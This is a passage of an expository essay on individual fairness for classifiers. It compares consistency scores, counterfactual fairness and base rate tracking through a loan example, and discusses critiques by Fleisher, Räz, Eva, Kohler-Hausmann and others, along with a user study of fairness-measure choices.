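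The quality of the learned distance depended on the labels. On Adult, with a radius of 0.1, a network trained on exact distances classified pairs of records as close or not close with 95 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 82 per cent when the labels were only "close" or "not close", and 62 per cent when they indicated which of two records was closer to a third. With the close/not close labels, the network almost never missed a pair that was truly close, so nearly all its errors were pairs of different people classified as similar. Training a classifier on such a distance is stricter than necessary, and in the extreme would push it towards the same decision for everyone.

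The labels came from the team's own causal models, so they were correct by construction on the artificial data, but on Adult and COMPAS their accuracy depended on how accurate the assumed equations were.

### Coarser records and better scores

A neighbourhood score can improve because the records change, even if the lender's rule stays the same. For the 1,000 applicants with scores spaced 0.01 apart and a cut-off at 5, consistency is 0.997. If the lender rounds every score down to a whole number, the decisions stay the same, and so does the flip rate. But each applicant now shares a score with about 100 others, who all get the same decision, so consistency rises to 1.

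Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups*, studied the effects of coarsening records to protect privacy. Their main technique, k-anonymity, replaces exact values with broader categories and deletes some records until every remaining record matches at least k − 1 others. (This k is unrelated to the number of neighbours.) They trained a classifier on Adult, COMPAS and ACSIncome (a newer set of US census records) before and after coarsening, and repeated each experiment 40 times. They applied the same broad categories to the test records.

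Arcolezi and colleagues' closest measure to consistency is the average difference between a person's prediction and those of their 100 nearest neighbours, weighted by similarity. They measured distance as the straight-line distance between records and used no causal model. On all three datasets, the average difference shrank as k increased and was almost zero from k = 10. They attribute the improvement mainly to records becoming more alike, and warn against presenting it as fairer treatment.

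Two other scores are less reliable than the average difference. The largest ratio of a difference in predictions to a distance, which estimates the Lipschitz constant, got worse on Adult for k between 2 and 50. This maximum can depend on a single pair, which is why Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use the 99th percentile instead. Arcolezi and colleagues also interpret a fall in their neighbourhood consistency score as an improvement, but their formula counts the neighbours who get the same prediction, so a lower score should mean less agreement.

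Meanwhile, differences between groups grew. On Adult, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions rose from 0.38 in the original data to almost 0.68 at k = 100. Among people whose actual outcome was favourable, the gap rose from 0.2 to nearly 0.8. Gaps this large also rule out a near-constant classifier as the explanation, since a constant classifier would have no gap. The increases were slight when race was the protected attribute. The general pattern also held for random forests and neural networks.

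Arcolezi and colleagues didn't measure counterfactual fairness, but the gap between the groups sets a minimum for the flip rate under one assumption, that no common cause links sex with the rest of the record. Write Ŷ₁ and Ŷ₀ for the decisions that the same person would get with A = 1 and A = 0. Then

P(Ŷ₁ = 1) − P(Ŷ₀ = 1) ≤ P(Ŷ₁ = 1 and Ŷ₀ = 0) ≤ flip rate

The left side is the difference in approval rates if we set everyone's A to 1 and then to 0. Under the assumption, it equals the observed gap. It is also the share of people who gain approval when A changes from 0 to 1 minus the share who lose it, so it can't exceed the share who gain, which is part of the flip rate. The flip rate on Adult must therefore have been at least 0.38 before coarsening and about 0.68 at k = 100, when the neighbourhood score was almost perfect. The assumption holds only approximately for Adult, given the non-causal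 links that Plečko and Bareinboim found there.

For neighbours to agree so well while men and women fare so differently, most close neighbours must be of the same sex. Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues (2022) point out in *A clarification of the nuances in the fairness metrics landscape* that this can happen even when the distance measure excludes sex.

They also give an alternative score that compares only people from different groups:

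(1/n₁n₀) Σᵢ Σⱼ e^(−d(i, j)) |Ŷ(i) − Ŷ(j)|

where i runs over the n₁ people with A = 1 and j over the n₀ people with A = 0. Higher values mean more unequal treatment, and the exponential gives close pairs the most weight. For the eight loan applicants, with distance measured on credit scores, rule H, which approves only people with A = 0, scores 0.20. Among neighbours from the same group, that rule had looked perfectly consistent. But rule G, the cut-off at a credit score of 4, scores only 0.02 although it flips half the decisions, while rule F, which treats every applicant like their twin, scores 0.17. Comparing across groups exposes the direct use of A, but as long as the distance uses recorded features, it still favours the rule that fails counterfactual fairness.

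## Whether passing both tests shows that decisions are fair

A lender whose classifier has a consistency of 1 and a counterfactual flip rate of 0 may want to tell applicants that it treats each of them fairly. Its argument would go like this:

1. A classifier is fair to individuals if it treats similar people similarly and would treat each person the same had their protected attribute been different.
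2. Perfect consistency shows that it treats similar people similarly.
3. A flip rate of 0 shows that it would treat each person the same had their protected attribute been different.
4. The classifier is therefore fair to individuals.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but critics have disputed all three.

### Equal treatment can be equally bad

A lender who refuses everybody scores perfectly on both measures. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, uses the similar case of an admissions system that rejects every applicant to argue that similar treatment isn't enough for fairness. Students who would have done well at college still have grounds to complain. In Fleisher's second case, the developers of a system that predicts reoffending add the same large amount to everyone's risk score for no reason. The gaps between people's scores stay the same, so the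 Lipschitz condition still holds, as does counterfactual fairness if it held before.

One reply is that these systems are wrong without being unfair. The framework of Ben-David and colleagues supports this reply, because they hold that fairness always involves a comparison. If a university rejects someone who later graduates with distinction elsewhere, it may simply have misjudged the applicant. The applicant has a stronger claim of unfairness if a friend from the same school got in with lower grades. By that standard, a lender who refuses everyone treats nobody unfairly, even though many of the refusals are mistakes.

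Fleisher rejects the reply. On many accounts, fairness requires treatment that the decision-maker can justify to the person affected, and few of us would correct a rejected student who called the system unfair. If the reply succeeded, fairness would matter less, because a fair system could still make plainly immoral decisions. The disagreement is partly about what "fair" means, but on either view the lender needs more than these two scores to answer a refused applicant.

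Similar treatment can also harm people who want different things. Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) show in *Preference-Informed Fairness* that requiring similar treatment may leave people with outcomes they like less. For example, two similar borrowers may prefer different kinds of loan, and both could lose if the lender has to offer them the same mix of loans.

### Reversing and folding the scores

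Neither measure depends on which decision is favourable. If a lender turns every approval into a refusal and every refusal into an approval, both scores stay the same. Suppose the lender sets the chance of approval at (7 − U)/6 instead of (U − 1)/6, so that the least reliable payers have the best chance. The new rule is still counterfactually fair and satisfies the Lipschitz condition on U with the same constant.

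Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that a lender can also reverse the order of applicants' chances of approval in only part of the range. Suppose it "folds" the range between 0.4 and 0.6. Chances below 0.4 stay the same, and those above 0.6 drop by 0.4. In between, the order reverses, so 0.5 becomes 0.3 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. No two people's chances end up further apart than before, so a rule that satisfied the Lipschitz condition still does, and the pairwise version of consistency can't fall. The new chance depends only on the old one, so a counterfactually fair rule stays counterfactually fair.

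If many members of one group have chances between 0.4 and 0.6, the fold puts the weaker ones ahead of the stronger. If the weaker ones later default, the lender could use this as an excuse to refuse the whole group. This is the self-fulfilling prophecy that Dwork and colleagues wanted individual fairness to prevent. The fold also lowers the chances of everyone above that range, so Räz concedes that it would suit only a lender willing to accept this in order to harm the group. Group criteria would detect some such manipulations.

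An auditor could rule out both the reversal and the fold by requiring that the lender never prefer a less qualified applicant to a more qualified one. But Fleisher warns that existing oppression affects who has the chance to become qualified, so ranking people by merit is likely to reproduce that oppression. The lender would also have to say whether the more qualified applicant is the one with the higher credit score X or the one with the higher U.

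### Who decides who is similar

Consistency is evidence of similar treatment only if the nearest neighbours are similar in ways that matter. Räz shows that distance can be defined so that every rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Suppose every record contains something unique, such as a fingerprint, and any two different people are at distance 1. Chances of approval never differ by more than 1, so every rule satisfies the condition with L = 1. Consistency also becomes arbitrary, because everyone is equally close to everyone else and anyone could be chosen as a nearest neighbour.

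Some researchers propose to learn the distance by asking people which individuals are similar. Fleisher objects that human judges have biases, often without knowing it. Asking more judges averages out random mistakes, but not a prejudice that most of them share. Fleisher would still use human judgement, which moral philosophy also relies on. But he recommends checking the results against group criteria, which can reveal biases that only show up in totals.

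Judges also need a view about fairness before they can say who is similar. Fleisher compares two universities that both use race in admissions. One favours white applicants, who do better there partly because racism holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' scores on the SAT, an entrance exam, to make up for possible bias in the test and less access to preparation. It might treat a Black applicant with 1250 points as similar to a white applicant with 1400. We could define a distance for each university under which it treats similar applicants similarly, so we need a moral judgement about the use of race to prefer one policy to the other.

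A defender can reply that the distance is still useful for collecting such judgements and applying them to every case. Fleisher finds this promising, but a good consistency score is then evidence only that the lender applies a particular view of fairness evenly, not that the view is right.

Fleisher's last objection is that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, which clearly improves her application, but the committee still can't decide. If we measure each applicant's distance from an ideal student, Alice, and treat indecision as equal distance, then Bridget must be as far from Alice as Claire was both before and after the retake. But Claire must also be closer to Alice after the retake than before, so no set of distances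 can meet all three requirements.

This argument depends on treating indecision as exact equality. A distance metric could put Bridget and both versions of Claire close together without settling who is better, and the Lipschitz condition would then require only that they have similar chances. Fleisher suggests a partial ranking of similarity as another solution, but notes that it would constrain decisions less because it lacks magnitudes.

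### Base rate tracking

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that no principled method can determine the distance. One might train an algorithm to find the traits that best predict repayment and count people who share them as similar. But that algorithm might itself be unfair, and testing it with the Lipschitz condition would require another distance, and so on. Several equally accurate algorithms may also select different traits. Dwork and colleagues suggested that people could have a say in how they are compared. Eva replies that a member of a minority who is optimistic about race relations might choose a distance that ignores racial bias, and it would be strange if this choice made the algorithm fair.

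Eva asks for a procedure that covers every prediction task, which is more than a lender needs. A regulator could defend a distance measure for consumer loans without having one for film recommendations, but would still have to make the moral judgements that Fleisher describes.

Eva's alternative compares groups. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome in question, here repayment. Base rate tracking requires that

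average score when A = 1 − average score when A = 0 = base rate when A = 1 − base rate when A = 0

If 70 per cent of applicants with A = 1 repay and 60 per cent of those with A = 0 do, the two groups' average predicted chances of repayment must differ by 0.10. A larger gap would be more than the difference in their behaviour justifies. Eva thinks a smaller gap can be unfair too, for example if women reoffend much less often than men but get similar risk predictions.

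This requirement can conflict with counterfactual fairness. When U has the same distribution in both groups, every counterfactually fair score has the same average in both, so the lender can't reproduce a gap of 0.10. If the gap results from past discrimination, some people will consider it unfair for a score to reproduce it. Eva leaves that debate open but points out that a lender could predict different repayment rates and still give the disadvantaged group preferential treatment in its decisions.

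Base rate tracking also misses unfairness within a group. If the lender swaps the scores of a reliable applicant and an unreliable one from the same group, the group's average doesn't change. Eva replies that this isn't unfair to the group, and that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would detect many such swaps. But a single swap would hardly affect those criteria, and the reliable applicant would still have a complaint. Base rate tracking still requires moral choices, since somebody has to choose the groups and the outcome. If police record one group's crimes more often, the recorded base rates will reflect that.

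### The causal model as a moral choice

A causal model includes factual claims, such as that earlier lenders gave people with A = 1 a three-point advantage. The data can't fully test any such claim. Even if everyone agreed on the equations, the lender would still have to make moral choices in using them.

Whoever applies the tests has to decide which attributes to protect. Suppose race has no effect on parents' wealth, so the model treats that wealth as part of U. A lender could then refuse people for having poor parents, and the flip rate for race would still be 0. To object, we would have to argue that parental wealth should not affect the decision either, and add it to A.

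The distance and the causal model therefore both determine which differences between people may affect decisions. A distance based on credit scores lets the three-point advantage count, while a distance based on U doesn't. A causal model separates what came with group membership from what the applicant would have had in either group, and counterfactual fairness lets the lender use only the latter.

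### Can we change someone's race or sex?

Some critics, including the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, doubt that the counterfactual question makes sense at all. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), she argues that race is a social category that consists largely of how people and institutions treat those they place in it. She objects that researchers handle race like a drug that they could give to one person and withhold from an otherwise identical one. In her view, they can't isolate race this way because removing all of that social treatment would also remove what makes it race.

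Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the point to causal diagrams in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A structural causal model assumes that we can change one mechanism and leave the others alone. They object that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. Similarly, having a spouse is part of being married, not an effect of it, so we can't ask what would happen if someone stayed married but had no spouse. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), also warn that social categories may not allow the changes these counterfactuals require.

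Kusner and colleagues' definition predates these papers, but it answers part of the objection. The twin keeps only what A does not cause, so they may have grown up in a different neighbourhood and gone to a different school. However, the definition still assumes that something about the person would have stayed the same. The more of someone's life race shapes, the less U contains, and the harder it is to call the twin the same person.

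Another reply defines A as the race or sex that a decision-maker perceives. An auditor can change that, for example by putting a different name on a CV. This makes the question clearer but narrower. If only the lender's perception changes, the credit score stays the same, and the test becomes the attribute-flip test, which can't detect the three-point advantage.

A lender could also subtract the three points to correct for an advantage, without mentioning twins. This would require a claim about how earlier lenders treated a group, but nobody would have to imagine a particular applicant with a different race.

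The objection affects how to interpret consistency but not how to calculate it, since the calculation compares real people and changes nobody's race or sex. Measuring distance by credit score assumes that a score of 5 means the same thing in both groups, which is doubtful if lenders have treated the groups differently for decades. Correcting the distance requires an account of how group membership affected the credit record. If that account is a causal model with twins, the objection applies in full.

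### Two applicants with the same score

Suppose two applicants both have a credit score of 4. The first has A = 1 and U = 1, and got three of those points from earlier lenders' favouritism. The second has A = 0 and U = 4, and had no such help. Rule G, which requires a score of at least 4, approves both. Rule F, which requires a U of at least 4, approves only the second.

The case for treating them alike is strongest if they are equally likely to repay. A long credit history might help people manage debt, however they got it. Rule F would then reject one of two equally good borrowers because of something earlier lenders did, which that applicant may never have asked for or known about.

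But the second applicant reached the same score without the advantage. If repayment depends on U, this applicant is the safer borrower, and a lender who relies on the score alone misjudges both applicants. Rule G also prolongs the earlier favouritism, because the applicants it refuses for lack of that advantage can't build the credit histories that would raise their scores.

Part of this disagreement is factual. The lender can check whether past customers with equal scores repaid equally often in both groups. If those with A = 0 repaid more often, accuracy alone is a reason to take group membership into account. If they repaid equally often, the case for rule F has to rest on the moral claim that today's lenders and applicants should bear some of the burden of correcting past favouritism, which people can dispute even when they agree on all the facts.

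Passing both tests can't show that decisions are fair. Rule F passes both if the auditor measures distance on U, but that choice already assumes that equal scores don't make people alike. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) argues from political and legal philosophy that individual and group fairness don't fundamentally conflict. Similarly, rules F and G both treat like cases alike, but they use different standards for what makes two cases alike.

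### What people without AI expertise chose

Luo and colleagues asked people who might one day apply for a loan to choose fairness measures. They recruited 30 participants through social media and university channels and analysed the choices of 26. The other four thought fairness meant using the right information about whether a person could afford the loan. Eighteen of the 26 were aged 20 to 30, and 15 had never applied for a loan.

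Each participant spent nearly two hours with a researcher and an interactive program. The program showed a credit-rating model's predictions for 200 people from the German credit data, along with graphs of how the features were related. Participants chose the features they thought should be protected, then picked a measure for each one. The program gave plain-language explanations of eight measures, including their calculations, strengths and limitations. Participants could also design their own measures, and they set how much unfairness they would tolerate.

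The participants made 128 choices. Counterfactual fairness was the most popular with 31, followed by custom measures with 28 and equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among people with good credit, with 20. Consistency got 18, and nobody chose demographic parity. Twenty participants used different measures for different features. The participants also protected far more features than the law does, selecting about six on average. Fifteen included whether the applicant had a registered telephone.

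This supports counterfactual fairness less than it appears to, because "counterfactual fairness" in the program meant the attribute-flip test. Participants often chose it to remove the influence of irrelevant features, such as age or a telephone. They were not asked whether a credit score should be adjusted for an advantage that came with group membership, so the study can't show whether they would prefer rule F or rule G.

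Two participants combined consistency with the attribute-flip test for gender. One of the people who saw a connection between the two measures thought that satisfying one would make the other "also come true". This has some basis because decisions that meet the strict Lipschitz condition also pass the attribute-flip test if the distance doesn't depend on A. But consistency is only an average, and satisfying it doesn't guarantee that decisions pass the test.

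The participants also set strict limits. Those who chose the attribute-flip test for age accepted an average deviation of 6 per cent, compared with the 10 or 20 per cent that Luo and colleagues describe as common in expert practice. The sample was small and mostly young, so it can't represent borrowers in general, and a measure wouldn't be right just because people preferred it. Still, the study shows that people who have time to think about fairness may want more than one measure.

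### Choosing between imperfect classifiers

Since few useful classifiers satisfy every fairness criterion, Ben-David and colleagues ask how to compare unfair ones. They argue that a measure concerns individuals only if a limited number of people and the decisions they receive can prove a violation, whatever happens to everyone else. For example, two people are enough to prove that a rule breaks the Lipschitz condition.

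Consistency doesn't meet this standard. Suppose a refused applicant has an approved neighbour. If the pool gains enough near-copies of each, all with the same decision as the original, both applicants' decisions will match those of all their nearest neighbours. The consistency score can then be perfect even though the two original decisions haven't changed. Counterfactual fairness has a different problem. It compares a person with a counterfactual twin who may not exist in the data, and a refused applicant can't point to a hypothetical person as someone who got a loan.

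Ben-David and colleagues propose several ways to score unfairness, and these can give very different results. Suppose a lender approves one of ten similar applicants. Nine people can complain, so the share of mistreated people is 0.9. But the lender could make all ten decisions equal by refusing the one successful applicant, so the share of decisions that need changing is only 0.1. That change raises consistency with k = 9 from 0.8 to 1, although one person has lost a loan and nobody has gained anything.

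Ben-David and colleagues also suggest preferring one classifier to another if every group of people that proves the first unfair also proves the second unfair. This avoids adding up different people's complaints, but it leaves many classifiers unranked. The ranking also depends on who counts as similar. If equal credit scores make people similar, the two pairs of applicants who score 4 and 5 are evidence against rule F, and nobody is evidence against rule G, so rule G is better. If equal values of U make people similar, the pairs with U = 1 and U = 2 are evidence against rule G, and rule F is better. Ben-David and colleagues don't say which notion of individual fairness is best, because they think people have to decide this case by case.
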